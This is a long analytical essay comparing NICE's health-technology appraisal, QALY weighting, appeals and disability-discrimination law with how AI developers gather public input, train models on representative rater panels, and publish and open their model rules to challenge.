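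The panel's twenty-three members can reveal reasons that nobody had thought to put in a questionnaire, but they can't show how common those reasons are, and the choice of experts and examples affects what they conclude. A survey can estimate how common a view is if respondents understand the question. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the panel's conclusions as the public's considered view and dismiss the survey's results as ignorant.

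NICE treats both as advice. It has commissioned a larger study with the health department that combines a survey with interviews, and it used the dialogue to help design the study. The main phase began in January 2026, and the final report is due by the end of 2027, almost six years after the weights came in (NICE, *Questions from the public*, 2026). Even then, NICE has promised only to consider the impact on its methods, within government policy (NICE, *Questions from the public*, 2025). The dialogue's participants could not discuss the 2026 rise in the threshold because the government announced it ten weeks after their last workshop.

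### Public input to a model's rules

AI developers have begun to hold similar exercises. For Anthropic's collective constitution, released in 2023, researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults who were broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) describes how participants proposed rules for a model and voted on each other's proposals online. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The resulting constitution had 75 clauses.

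This was closer to a survey than to the NICE dialogue. Participants could write their own proposals, which made it more open than a fixed questionnaire, but they could vote on a statement without hearing what other people would lose by it. OpenAI's worldwide consultation on its Model Spec in 2025 was also advisory, and the company decided what to put in the document.

A developer also has to decide which public to ask. People in England fund the NHS and use it, so NICE has a natural population to consult. A thousand Americans have no obvious authority over the answers someone in Dhaka gets from a model. A worldwide sample solves that problem, but a rule that suits most people in the world may suit very few in a particular country.

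### Choosing raters by lottery

Sana and colleagues bring the public in earlier, by changing whose comparisons train the model. They adopt sortition, the method that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to choose members by lottery while ensuring the group matches the population.

Suppose 90 of 100 available raters are graduates, but only half the population is. A representative panel of ten needs five of each, so each graduate has a 5.6% chance of a place and each non-graduate a 50% chance. With many quotas at once, such as age, religion and education, some people may rarely fit on a panel that meets them all. An algorithm called LEXIMIN picks the lottery that satisfies the quotas and makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. People with the same relevant characteristics get the same chance.

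There are two ways to train a model on the result:

- **Hard Panel** draws one panel and uses only its members' comparisons. Each member counts equally, however many comparisons they made.
- **Soft Panel** keeps every rater but weights each by their chance of selection. In the example, a non-graduate counts nine times as much as a graduate.

Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the Hard Panel's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. This is because a rater with a 50% chance of selection appears in half of the possible panels, so averaging gives that rater a weight of one half.

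Sana and colleagues tested both schemes on PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographic details and preferences. It supplied 1,394 raters and 57,750 comparisons. The quotas covered seven characteristics of American adults: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas to within a tenth of each target had 145 members. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained models on the full pool and on US-Rep, PRISM's ready-made subset intended to represent Americans.

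To test the five models against the collective constitution, GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 clauses, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, which produced 15,000 rankings. A model scored 4 for first place and 0 for last.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score, 1B | Score, 3B | Score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
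| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The order was the same at every model size and under every scoring method. At 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel's answer beat the full pool's answer 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel's answer beat it 52.0% of the time.

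Sana and colleagues attribute these gains to better representation, but the gap between their two schemes makes that doubtful. Both schemes target the same population, and the proof shows that their objectives agree on average. If representation were the main cause, the Soft Panel should have gained nearly as much as the Hard Panel, though some difference is possible because the proof concerns the objective and not the finished model. Instead, models trained on the two small datasets did much better than those trained on the two large ones. Every model received the same number of updates, so training went through the Hard Panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full pool's twice. The order held when Sana and colleagues retrained the models on the small datasets with fewer updates, until they had changed about as much as the others, but training still went through the Hard Panel's data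 about 12 times.

A better control would be a model trained on ratings from 145 people chosen at random from the unrepresentative pool. If that model also beat the one trained on everyone, the size of the dataset would be a more likely explanation than who was in it. Testing several panels would also help, because Sana and colleagues drew only one, and it may have been a lucky draw. The Soft Panel avoids these problems, and its advantage is 2 percentage points above an even split. Some of that could come from giving each rater an equal say before weighting, since prolific raters counted for more in the full pool.

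The claim that the benefit grows with model size holds for only some comparisons. The Soft Panel's lead over the full pool doubled from 0.04 to 0.08. The Hard Panel's lead was 0.49, 0.56 and 0.53 at the three sizes, and US-Rep's lead shrank from 0.33 to 0.19.

The panel was also less American than its quotas imply. Only 56 of its 145 members were recorded as being in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. Sana and colleagues accepted this to have enough raters, and they acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Each quota also applies to only one characteristic, so a panel could meet its quotas for women and for Black members without including any Black women. Because an AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, the experiment has not yet shown that any member of the public would prefer the result.

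### A fair share of the voice

If the experiment had worked perfectly, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have had about seven of the 145 places and 5% of the influence on training. If the group previously had 1% of the raters, this would correct an unfairness that the developer created through recruitment. But it would give the group no priority for being worse off, because surgeons would get the same influence if they made up 5% of the population.

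Fair representation may change nothing on a question where the minority disagrees with everyone else. If 95 raters prefer one answer and 5 prefer another, the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of the majority's answer. Sana and colleagues use a penalty of 0.1 to keep a model close to its starting point. At that value, the theoretical optimum multiplies the model's initial odds of giving the majority's answer over the minority's by 19 to the tenth power, or about 6 trillion. Increasing the minority from 1 rater in 100 to 5 makes no difference that a user could detect.

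A modest priority weight wouldn't help on that question either. Counting each minority rater 1.7 times, as NICE does for QALYs in the most severe diseases, turns 5 votes into 8.5 against 95. The weight matters when the rest of the population is closely divided. If 51 raters prefer A and 49 prefer B, including all five from the minority, the weight raises B's total to 52.5 and B wins. A weight of 1.7 therefore lets a disadvantaged group decide close questions but gives it very little influence on questions where it stands alone. The group needs a floor on those questions, or a separate answer for its members.

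Using a representative panel can even reduce a disadvantaged group's priority. If a developer has deliberately recruited a tenth of its raters from a disadvantaged group that makes up a twentieth of its users, switching to a representative panel halves the group's influence. A developer should therefore state two weights for each group, one that makes its influence proportional to its share of users and another for any priority beyond that. Otherwise, the developer could present a correction for recruiting too few raters from a group as priority for that group, or remove a group's priority in the name of fairness.

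### Should a majority set a minority's weight?

A representative panel can also vote against giving disadvantaged groups any priority, as most of NICE's participants did in 2025. One objection is that the people who would lose from the weighting outnumbered those who would benefit. In a group of 23, a 5% minority has one member, who may have to argue alone with 22 others about whether their community deserves help.

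Majorities don't always vote in their own interest, though. The Citizens Council voted 15 to 10 in 2006 to favour the most disadvantaged, and surveys of inequality aversion also find many people willing to give up some total health for the poorest. Together, the Council's vote and the 2025 dialogue show that a minority's treatment can depend on when and how the public is asked. They don't show that public opinion has hardened, because the Council was asked about social class and public health programmes, while the dialogue was about the weight for severe disease.

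Public support is a better guide to severity weights than to group weights. Anyone can become severely ill, so a healthy majority voting on a severity weight is partly deciding how it would want the NHS to treat it later, which gives people a reason to be fair. A white voter deciding on extra weight for conditions that mainly affect Black patients, or an English speaker deciding on extra weight for an AI's answers in Bengali, knows they will never belong to the group the weight is meant to help.

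Leaving the decision to the minority would not solve the problem, because its members would be deciding how much other people should give up for them. It makes more sense to rely on the group for how a failure affects them, which they know best, and to give the wider public a say in how much to give up to prevent it. In the 2025 dialogue, for example, participants with African or Caribbean backgrounds often knew about sickle cell disease and argued that it was highly severe, while others tended to assume it was milder. Once they learned about the pain it causes, participants ranked it as highly severe. The minority's knowledge persuaded the group, although its votes on a weight for disadvantage did not. Something similar happened at the Council in 2008, when a member who used a wheelchair filled in NICE's standard quality-of-life questionnaire. Her score implied that she would be better off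 dead, which dismayed the other members, who could see that she was cheerful.

For this to work, a panel needs enough members from the affected group to speak with some confidence and to disagree with one another. A developer could recruit ten Bengali speakers to a panel of 40 and, if it held a vote, weight their votes down to match their share of users. It should publish each group's result as well as the overall result, which on its own would hide a split like the one in the dialogue.

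The panel should vote on consequences, because NICE's participants struggled with weights of 1.2 and 1.7 but could readily compare four treatments. In the earlier example, the developer could ask the panel whether preventing 40,000 wrong answers about medicines in Bengali is worth an extra 50,000 in English. English speakers are entitled to accept that loss on their own behalf, and their support would give the developer better grounds for the change than its own opinion. A vote against would carry less authority, because people who will never see the Bengali answers would be choosing to leave Bengali speakers with six times the error rate.

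## Published reasons, appeals and independence

When a panel votes on whether a minority deserves extra help, someone loses, however well the organisers chose its members. NICE and AI developers can't wait until everyone agrees about fairness, but they can give the losers reasons, a chance to prove those reasons wrong, and some assurance that decision-makers will follow their own rules. The best-known account of how to do this is accountability for reasonableness, which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed in 1997. They had American health insurers in mind, which makes it unusually relevant to AI companies, since both are private firms making choices for people who never elected them.

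### The four conditions

Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, sets out the conditions, which amount to the following:

1. Publicity: the decision-maker publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
2. Relevance: fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting varied needs from a limited budget.
3. Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
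4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three.

The argument for these procedures is that they can make decisions acceptable to people who disagree about priorities. Someone who wants the NHS to produce as much health as possible and someone who wants it to help the worst off first can't both have the rule they prefer. But each might accept losing if the committee heard their evidence and decided for reasons they recognise as relevant, even if they would have weighed those reasons differently. Daniels and Sabin also expected published reasons to build up like case law. A committee that counted carers' distress when it assessed one drug would have to explain itself if it ignored carers when it assessed the next.

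Several national and regional bodies, including NICE, have adopted the framework since the late 1990s, according to Charlton and DiStefano in *The ethical canary*.

### What a fair process leaves open

The relevance condition attracts the most criticism. Heinrichs summarises three objections from the philosopher Alex Friedman. First, reasonable people disagree about which reasons are relevant. Whether age should count, for instance, depends on whether one thinks lives, years of life or chances of a full lifespan matter equally. Second, they disagree about which questions are open to reasonable disagreement, since some people regard the sanctity of life as beyond dispute and others don't regard it as a reason at all. Third, even people who agree on the list of reasons may disagree just as sharply about their weights.

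The objection about weights is the most damaging for a body that wants to favour the worse off. Most participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue accepted that severity was relevant, but that did not settle how much weight it should have.

Another philosopher, Gabriele Badano, thinks the condition is too permissive because it allows cost-effectiveness analysis, which adds up benefits across people, so many small gains can outweigh one person's large loss. He would allow only principles that nobody could reject if everyone were looking for principles all could accept. This protects individuals, but it pushes a decision-maker towards comparing complaints one person at a time, and so towards the max-min rule, which sets no limit on how much everyone else can lose.

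Charlton and DiStefano argue that a fair process can't guarantee a just result. When two people toss a coin, either outcome is fair because neither is morally better. But some ways of allocating health care are morally better than others, so a committee that follows every step correctly can still reach an unjust decision. Public support doesn't solve the problem either, because a racist society might support allocating care by race.

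One reply is that Daniels and Sabin offered a way to make decisions legitimate while people still disagree about justice, and that critics who want a guarantee would need a theory of justice that everyone accepts. This is a fair defence of having a process, but it doesn't show that losers ought to be satisfied with one. Charlton and DiStefano note that decisions can meet strong resistance even in countries where people trust their political institutions.

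Charlton and DiStefano's own remedy is to check whether a body's broad values, principles for action, specific standards and judgements about particular cases fit together. At NICE these might be fairness, priority for severe disease, the weight of 1.7 and the verdict on one drug. Persistent conflict between these levels is a warning that something is wrong. NICE's severity weights would trigger that warning, because NICE took their average from an end-of-life rule that it had decided lacked support. Charlton and DiStefano accept that a body can be coherent and still immoral, so passing the test proves much less than failing it.

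### Unequal effects that nobody chose

Designers of prediction software face the same disagreement in mathematical form. Suppose a program flags patients for extra care, and 50 of 100 people in one group will become seriously ill, compared with 20 of 100 in another. In both groups it flags 80% of those who will fall ill and 10% of those who won't. The error rates are equal, but 89% of the people it flags in the first group will become ill (40 of 45), compared with 67% in the second (16 of 24). No program can have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have the same rate of illness.

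The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong concluded in 2020 that choosing between such standards is a political question and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone. He proposed deciding it through accountability for reasonableness. A developer would publish the standard it picked and its reasons, and the people affected could contest both.

Heinrichs thinks research on algorithmic fairness also exposes a gap in the framework. The relevance condition tests the reasons that go into a decision, but a procedure can treat groups differently even if none of those reasons mention them. He cites a program that chose patients for intensive care management by predicting their future costs. Among patients with the same past costs, people of colour were in significantly worse health, so the program underestimated their needs. An older American policy on kidney transplants had a similar effect without machine learning.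 It aimed to get the most QALYs from each organ by matching tissue closely. Most donors were white, so people of colour received fewer transplants, although every reason behind the policy was medically respectable.

None of the four conditions requires anyone to collect evidence of unequal effects, although Daniels and Sabin could reply that the third condition already covers the problem by making such evidence grounds for revision. Heinrichs's amendment, a duty to measure how a rule affects different groups, is therefore modest and sensible. NICE's distributional analyses are voluntary and rare, which shows why a duty is needed.

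Matching kidneys less closely would give people of colour more transplants but gain fewer QALYs overall. Even after measuring both effects, somebody has to decide how many QALYs the fairer distribution is worth. The process was meant to handle disagreements about such decisions.

### Why a read-only model was unfair

Publishing reasons is of limited use to people who can't test them. In 2006 NICE restricted donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, to patients whose disease was moderate. Its decision relied heavily on an economic model in a spreadsheet. NICE gave the drug's supplier, Eisai, a read-only copy, which the company could inspect but not rerun with different figures. Eisai went to court. The High Court rejected its complaint about the read-only copy but found against NICE on discrimination, and Eisai appealed.

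As an invented example, suppose a model in which a drug delays residential care by two months gives a cost of £45,000 per QALY, but Eisai thinks the delay is three months. With a read-only copy, Eisai can dispute the assumption but can't show whether correcting it would lower the cost to £43,000, which wouldn't change the decision, or to £29,000, which could. It also can't test the model for faults by entering extreme values and checking whether the results make sense.

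In May 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to release a working copy of the model. NICE had asked companies to comment on the model, whose reliability was central to the appraisal, but companies were at a significant disadvantage in giving an intelligent response if they couldn't run it. NICE had argued that they already had enough information and that releasing the model would take time and money. The court acknowledged how much NICE had disclosed, but didn't think these reasons justified withholding a working copy.

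Eisai had won the right to test the calculation, but NICE kept its restriction after consulting again with the working model. It did not recommend donepezil for mild disease until 2011, after a fresh review.

### Two dementia drugs sent back

Nearly 18 years after that ruling, Eisai again complained that it couldn't test NICE's figures. Lecanemab, from Eisai, and donanemab, from Eli Lilly, are infusions that modestly slow early Alzheimer's disease. NICE's *Final draft guidance finds benefits of 2 Alzheimer’s treatments remain too small*, published in June 2025, rejected both because their benefits didn't justify the cost. The companies appealed, and a five-member panel heard the cases online in January 2026, with members of the public watching. The panel included a NICE non-executive director, a lay member and representatives of industry and the health service.

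Disagreeing with a recommendation isn't enough to win an appeal. A company has to show that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that was unreasonable given the evidence. The panel upheld six of the 14 points it considered across the two appeals. These were the main ones:

| Complaint | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to examine infusion costs | Upheld | Upheld |
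| Unreasonable figures for carers' quality of life | Upheld | Upheld |
| No chance to answer criticism of long-term data | – | Upheld |
| No analysis that included unpaid care | – | Upheld |
| Inadequate reasons for rejecting the company's infusion costs | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Unfair use of harms such as "false hope" | Dismissed | Dismissed |

The dispute over infusion costs closely resembled the one in 2008. Lilly estimated that one infusion would cost about £207 to give, but the committee preferred the £432 estimate from NHS England, which would pay for the treatment. NHS England explained its estimate only four working days before the committee's third meeting, in a document that relied on hundreds or thousands of billing codes. According to NICE's *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026), which records the panel's decision, Lilly later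 needed 58 hours to check the codes and reported several errors.

NICE's staff had a reasonable defence. They had passed on the document as soon as they received it, neither company had asked for a delay, and the document explained an existing estimate without proposing a new one. They also argued, according to NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026), that lecanemab would have been too expensive on either side's figures. The panel replied that the committee had been undecided before it saw the document and had made up its mind afterwards, so the companies should have had time to answer it. Eisai's lawyer argued that the fairness of the process did not depend on whether it affected the final result, and the panel in effect agreed on infusion costs.

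The panel was less demanding about small sums. Eisai also complained that the committee had accepted £250 for a genetic test when Scotland's health service put the cost at £41.10. The panel dismissed the complaint because the test barely affected the cost per QALY and a committee needn't investigate every discrepancy in depth. Eisai had used the £250 figure itself until the third meeting.

The complaint about carers was about substance. The committee had used results from EQ-5D, NICE's standard quality-of-life questionnaire. Carers scored 0.80 when the patient's dementia was mild and 0.76 when it was severe. The difference is 0.04 QALYs a year per carer, or about 15 days in full health. Severe dementia can mean incontinence, paranoia and being unable to hold a conversation. Yet 38.6% of carers of people with severe dementia had a perfect score, slightly more than the 37.8% in mild cases.

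Both companies preferred a study in which people assigned values to vignettes, or written descriptions of carers' lives. It put the drop at around 30%, which would be 0.24 QALYs a year, or 88 days, from a starting point of 0.80. The committee objected that the vignettes included things that aren't strictly health, such as having less time to oneself, and that Lilly hadn't properly justified abandoning the standard questionnaire. The committee tried to compensate by assuming that each patient had 1.8 carers, all as badly affected as the main one, which raises the loss from 15 days to 26.

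The panel called it "illogical" to keep using the EQ-5D questionnaire when the committee knew its results were gross underestimates. NICE's rules preferred EQ-5D but allowed alternatives, so the preference didn't justify the committee's choice. A standard measure protects against companies choosing the one that makes their drug look best, but that protection is of little use if scores on the standard measure barely differ between mild and severe dementia.

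The panel faced a similar question about which losses count when it considered unpaid care. Lilly told the panel that unpaid care makes up half the cost of dementia, nearly £21 billion a year in the UK. NICE's staff said the rules covered only care the state would otherwise provide, unless the health secretary directed NICE to look more widely. The panel found that the committee could at least have considered a separate analysis, and found no evidence that it had, but it didn't say that the cost of unpaid care should change the result.

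Nobody appeared at either hearing for the patients who would lose if the NHS paid for these drugs. At the donanemab hearing, a committee member pointed out that NICE must also consider other people's health. Those other patients have carers too, and NICE's threshold includes no separate figure for what those carers lose. If NICE measures carers' losses more generously only for patients who would receive the new drugs, its decisions will favour those drugs. The appeal system corrects mistakes that hurt a company much more reliably than mistakes that hurt people who don't know they are affected.

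The panel couldn't approve the drugs itself, so it sent both back to the committee, which met for a fourth time on 8 July. By the end of that month, Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions and begun price talks with NHS England, but Lilly had not yet accepted them (The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs*, 2026). In September, neither drug was available for routine NHS use (pharmaphorum's *UK needs 'clearer path for dementia diagnosis and treatment'*). In November, the former prime minister David Cameron joined 48 specialists and former health ministers in calling for a dedicated dementia drugs fund (BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*, a summary of a Telegraph report). Such a fund could pay for the drugs without anyone comparing them with other care the NHS might buy.

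### Who sets the threshold

By the time the committee reconsidered the drugs, the government had raised NICE's threshold. One manufacturer expected the higher threshold to apply at the next meeting, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer’s treatments donanemab and lecanemab* (2026). A company that had spent months arguing about the cost of an infusion could therefore gain from a decision unrelated to its evidence.

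Regulations made in 2026 let ministers direct NICE on the threshold. The case for this power is democratic, since the threshold affects how much public money goes on medicines, and voters can remove ministers but not NICE's board. A committee can still judge each treatment independently once ministers have set the limit. There is much to be said for this division of labour, because NICE never had a strong claim to decide by itself what the country should pay for a QALY.

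But a decision by an elected minister can still fail to meet the conditions that apply to NICE. The trade deal behind the rise protected British medicines from American tariffs. Avoiding tariffs may save jobs and may be a good reason for the rise, but it isn't based on patients' needs. A government that relies on it ought to publish how many jobs it expects to save and how much health it expects other patients to lose, so that people can dispute the exchange on its merits.

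The routes of appeal are also badly out of proportion to the stakes. Lilly could get a hearing because it had only four days to check one cost for one drug, but patients who lose care because ministers raised the threshold for every drug have no equivalent panel. Campaigners have turned to a legal challenge instead. Courts in such cases mainly examine whether ministers had the power to act and used it properly, so a judge could find the regulations lawful without deciding whether £35,000 is too much.

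In an AI company, a chief executive could similarly overrule whoever sets the weights. Keeping the two roles apart would still help, because the executive would have to put the instruction in writing, with a date and a reason, and the staff who apply it would report its effects on each group. Without that record, users couldn't tell whether a change was based on evidence or made to please a large customer.

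### Model specifications as published reasons

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are AI developers' closest equivalents to NICE's published guidance, and both do well at giving reasons. The January 2026 constitution explains most of its instructions at length because Anthropic thinks a model that understands the reasons will behave better in situations nobody foresaw. The explanations are therefore written largely for the model. A user who dislikes the result can learn from them what Anthropic was thinking, but won't find a response to their own objection.

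Neither document contains anything like a weight of 1.7. By default, OpenAI's model should apply the same reasoning and standards of accuracy to every demographic group, which resembles giving every QALY the same weight. Anthropic lists, in no particular order, values that Claude should weigh when a request might cause harm, and these include both equal treatment of individuals and the protection of vulnerable groups. A reader couldn't work out from the text how much Anthropic would let one group lose to protect another.

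Anthropic is more specific about one trade-off between users. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and to choose the best policy for responding to all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to answer even if most senders have bad intentions. This is the right way to think about the needle-exchange worker who wants frank information about drug doses, but it covers only the two extremes, and most of the hard cases lie between them.

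OpenAI keeps dated versions of its document and a public log of changes, so outsiders can see when a rule appeared or disappeared. Anthropic replaced its 2023 list of principles with a much longer, quite different text, so comparing the two line by line explains little. A useful record would also give the reason for each change and its measured effect on different groups of users.

Both companies fall furthest short in letting people contest the rules. OpenAI invites feedback and has consulted the public, but neither company's document gives an outvoted user a right to a reasoned reply or to a hearing before people the company doesn't employ. Anthropic says it has sought comments on the constitution from Claude models and wants to develop ways for Claude to flag disagreement, and people subject to the model's defaults could reasonably ask for the same.

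A more basic difference from NICE's guidance is that a model specification only states an aim, whereas the NHS has to fund a drug that NICE recommends. The model's behaviour also depends on the raters, their instructions, the mixture of training data and how the developer turned judgements into rewards. A company could write admirable rules about fairness and still train a model that gives the majority's answer every time. If it publishes only the rules, critics are in roughly the same position as Eisai was with its read-only spreadsheet.

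### A working copy of a trained model

For a preference-trained model, a working copy would let outsiders change part of the training and see how the model's answers change. The easiest version to produce would cover the reward model. It would contain the raters' comparisons, their relevant group memberships with names removed, and the code that turns comparisons into scores.

Suppose raters made 1,000 comparisons between two answers, A and B, to a medical question asked in Bengali. Bengali speakers made 100 of the comparisons and preferred B in 90 of them. Other raters, who mostly used machine translation, made the other 900 and preferred A in 590. A won by 600 to 400. A read-only copy would show only that A had the higher score.

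With a working copy, a Bengali patients' group could find the weight at which the result changes. If each Bengali speaker's comparison counts w times, A gets 590 + 10w and B gets 310 + 90w, so B wins once w is above 3.5. Few developers would agree to a weight that large. But the group might discover that a faulty translation had affected 200 of the other comparisons, 170 of which favoured A. Without those 200, A leads by only 430 to 370 at equal weights, and B wins once w is above 1.75, so correcting the data would halve the weight the group needs to ask for.

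People don't use the reward model itself, though, and a change in its scores may have little effect on final answers, just as the group priority in Ding and colleagues' experiments barely changed the trained model. A better working copy would therefore include a small language model that outsiders could retrain with different weights. The developer could repeat the most promising changes on a larger model. For written rules, outsiders could change one rule, run the same questions again and compare the answers.

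Developers would have legitimate worries about releasing all this, because detailed records could identify raters and a reward model could help someone train a model to evade safety limits. A company can address much of that concern by keeping the data on its own computers, accepting requests for specific changes and returning the results, with an outside auditor checking that it ran them honestly. This would be slower than handing over a file, but critics could still test alternatives without relying on the company's word.

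Challengers also need time and expertise to make use of access. Lilly could pay specialists for 58 hours of work and send a lawyer to the hearing. A Bengali patients' group probably couldn't, so a developer that wanted real challenges would have to fund some of them and give people weeks to prepare. It should also tell English-speaking users about any challenge that might make the answers they get worse, and let them run the same tests. A model's defaults are easier to revise than a decision to fund a drug, so the developer needn't delay every release until all objections are settled. It could set a deadline for answering each one and publish its answer with the challengers' figures.

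## Discrimination law as a limit on weights

A developer that publishes its reasons and answers every challenge can still break discrimination law. People have used it to make three different complaints about how public bodies set priorities. Disabled people's organisations argue that the QALY undervalues extending a disabled person's life. In the Eisai case, the drug company and the Alzheimer's Society complained that a memory test gave misleading scores for people with limited English or learning disabilities. And when a rule openly favours one group, as Pharmac's ethnicity criterion did, people outside the group may say that it discriminates against them.

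Extra weight could make up for an undervalued gain, but it can't correct a misleading test. People outside a favoured group also object to the weight itself.

### Whether the QALY discriminates against disabled people

The argument that it does has five steps:

1. The QALY gives a year lived with a disability a value below 1.
2. Extending a disabled person's life, without changing the disability, therefore gains fewer QALYs than extending a non-disabled person's life by the same time.
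3. A body that pays up to a fixed amount per QALY will pay less for the disabled person's extra years.
4. The difference comes from the disability and not from how well the treatment works.
5. Paying less to extend someone's life because they are disabled is discrimination.

Suppose a treatment adds ten years to the life of each of two patients, one in full health and one with a disability that sets quality of life at 0.6. The first patient gains 10 QALYs and the second gains 6. At £30,000 per QALY, a health service would pay at most £300,000 to treat the first and £180,000 to treat the second, so a treatment costing £240,000 would be acceptable value only for the patient without a disability.

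The 0.6 may be too low because, as *Moving to Personalized Medicine Requires Personalized Health Plans* points out, people without a disability expect life with it to be worse than people who have it say it is. Using disabled people's own ratings could correct this, but it would weaken the case for treating the disability while strengthening the case for extending disabled people's lives. If they put the value at 0.8, the ten extra years would gain 8 QALYs instead of 6, while ten years of a complete cure would gain only 2 instead of 4.

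The two-patient example also simplifies how QALYs affect payment, because NICE normally makes one decision about a heart drug for everyone with the same heart condition, including wheelchair users, rather than choosing between individuals. The discount matters most when a treatment is for the disabling condition itself, as with a drug that keeps people with a muscle-wasting disease alive for longer without restoring movement. Every patient then has a low quality-of-life value, so each added year counts for less. NICE's severity weight may offset this. If the quality-of-life value is 0.6, a weight of 1.7 brings each added year to about 1, but a condition that qualifies only for the weight of 1.2 would still have each added year counted as 0.72.

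Defenders of the QALY reply that placing a low value on life with a disability also helps disabled people, because it leaves the room for improvement that makes treating a disability worth paying for. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) considered this defence in its 2024 rule, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities*. HHS agreed that measuring improvements in quality of life often helps disabled people, but did not accept that this excuses placing less value on the years a treatment adds to their lives. HHS's position seems right, because someone who needs a drug to stay alive gains nothing from a scale that favours treating another person's pain.

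HHS also rejected the defence that the QALY is "only one step" in a decision that depends on other factors too, because a discriminatory step can still affect the result.

The best remaining defence is opportunity cost. Spending £240,000 to give the disabled patient 6 QALYs would deprive other patients of 8, and some of those patients are disabled too. This is a good reason to keep some limit on spending, but it doesn't show that the limit should be lower for people with disabilities. Not all opponents of the QALY reject limits. The National Council on Disability, a US federal agency that has called for a moratorium on using QALYs in public insurance, complained in a letter that people had wrongly understood it to oppose cost-effectiveness analysis in general (NCD (2022)).

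### Counting added years equally

One alternative values each added year of life equally for every patient, while still counting improvements in quality during the years patients would have lived anyway. American analysts call this the equal value of life years gained. The table compares the two methods for patients with five years left at a quality of life of 0.6. For simplicity, it gives each added year a value of 1.

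| Treatment | QALYs gained | Gain with added years counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Adds five years at 0.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Raises quality to 0.9, adds no time | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Raises quality to 0.9 and adds five years | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Equal counting answers the complaint by valuing five extra years the same for these patients as for someone in full health. But it ignores how well people live during those years. Under standard QALY counting, the treatment that extends life and improves its quality scores 3 QALYs more than the one that only extends life. Under equal counting, the difference is only 1.5. Disabled patients who care about the quality of those five years might find 1.5 far too low.

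Equal counting also raises the most a health service would pay for the treatment that only adds time. At £30,000 for each unit of gain, that limit rises from £90,000 to £150,000, and the extra £60,000 could have bought other patients 2 QALYs. A committee can look at both calculations and explain its choice when they support different decisions.

A developer could build a similar bias into its measure of harm. Suppose the wrong deadline in the earlier example costs the lawyer £800 in fees and the cleaner £700 in rent. If the developer measured harm in money, the lawyer's loss would count for more, although the cleaner might lose her home. Before anyone applies a weight, the developer should check any unit that makes the measured size of people's gains depend on their income or health.

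### Oregon's list

The legal argument about valuing disabled lives predates NICE. Around 1990, Oregon proposed to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to many more residents. To pay for this, it would stop covering treatments it considered less effective or less necessary. A state commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments, and the legislature would fund as many pairs as the budget allowed, starting from the top. By March 1993 the list had 688 pairs, according to Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993).

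The commission based its early rankings partly on a telephone survey in which Oregonians rated how bad it would be to live with various symptoms and limitations. Most respondents were therefore imagining disabilities they didn't have.

Oregon needed federal permission, and in August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. The legal analysis published with Sullivan (1992) found considerable evidence that the list rested in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a nondisabled person's. That premise was inconsistent with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which Congress had passed two years earlier. Sullivan invited the state to fix the problem and reapply.

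Oregon revised its ranking process and dropped the survey's quality-of-life ratings. NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier* reports that the Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993 but still had concerns about compliance with the Act and asked for further changes based on a Justice Department opinion. Many disability organisations remained opposed. Education Week reports that 71 national disability and other advocacy groups had written to President Clinton against the plan, and that critics feared it would deny necessary care to poor children as well as disabled people.

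The refusal delayed cover for the people who stood to gain it under the plan. It was also a government department's reading of the Act in a permit decision, not a court ruling. But the eventual approval shows that the objection was narrow. Oregon could still rank treatments and refuse to pay for those at the bottom, provided the ranking didn't place a lower value on disabled people's lives.

### What American law restricts now

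Section 1182 of the Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed in 2010, bars the federal government from using a cost-per-QALY threshold, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide what Medicare covers or how much it pays. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people.

The 2024 HHS rule reaches further, applying to organisations that receive money from the department, including state Medicaid agencies and most hospitals. Its section *Value assessment methods* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) bars them from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny someone a service or offer it on worse terms.

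HHS wanted to restrict how organisations use a measure, not the calculation itself, so it did not ban the QALY by name. Researchers can still publish QALY results. If a study prices a drug by several methods, a state Medicaid agency can generally use the prices from methods that don't discount disabled people's added years, but it may break the rule if it uses the others. Combining a discounted measure with more favourable ones doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since the discount may still affect the price.

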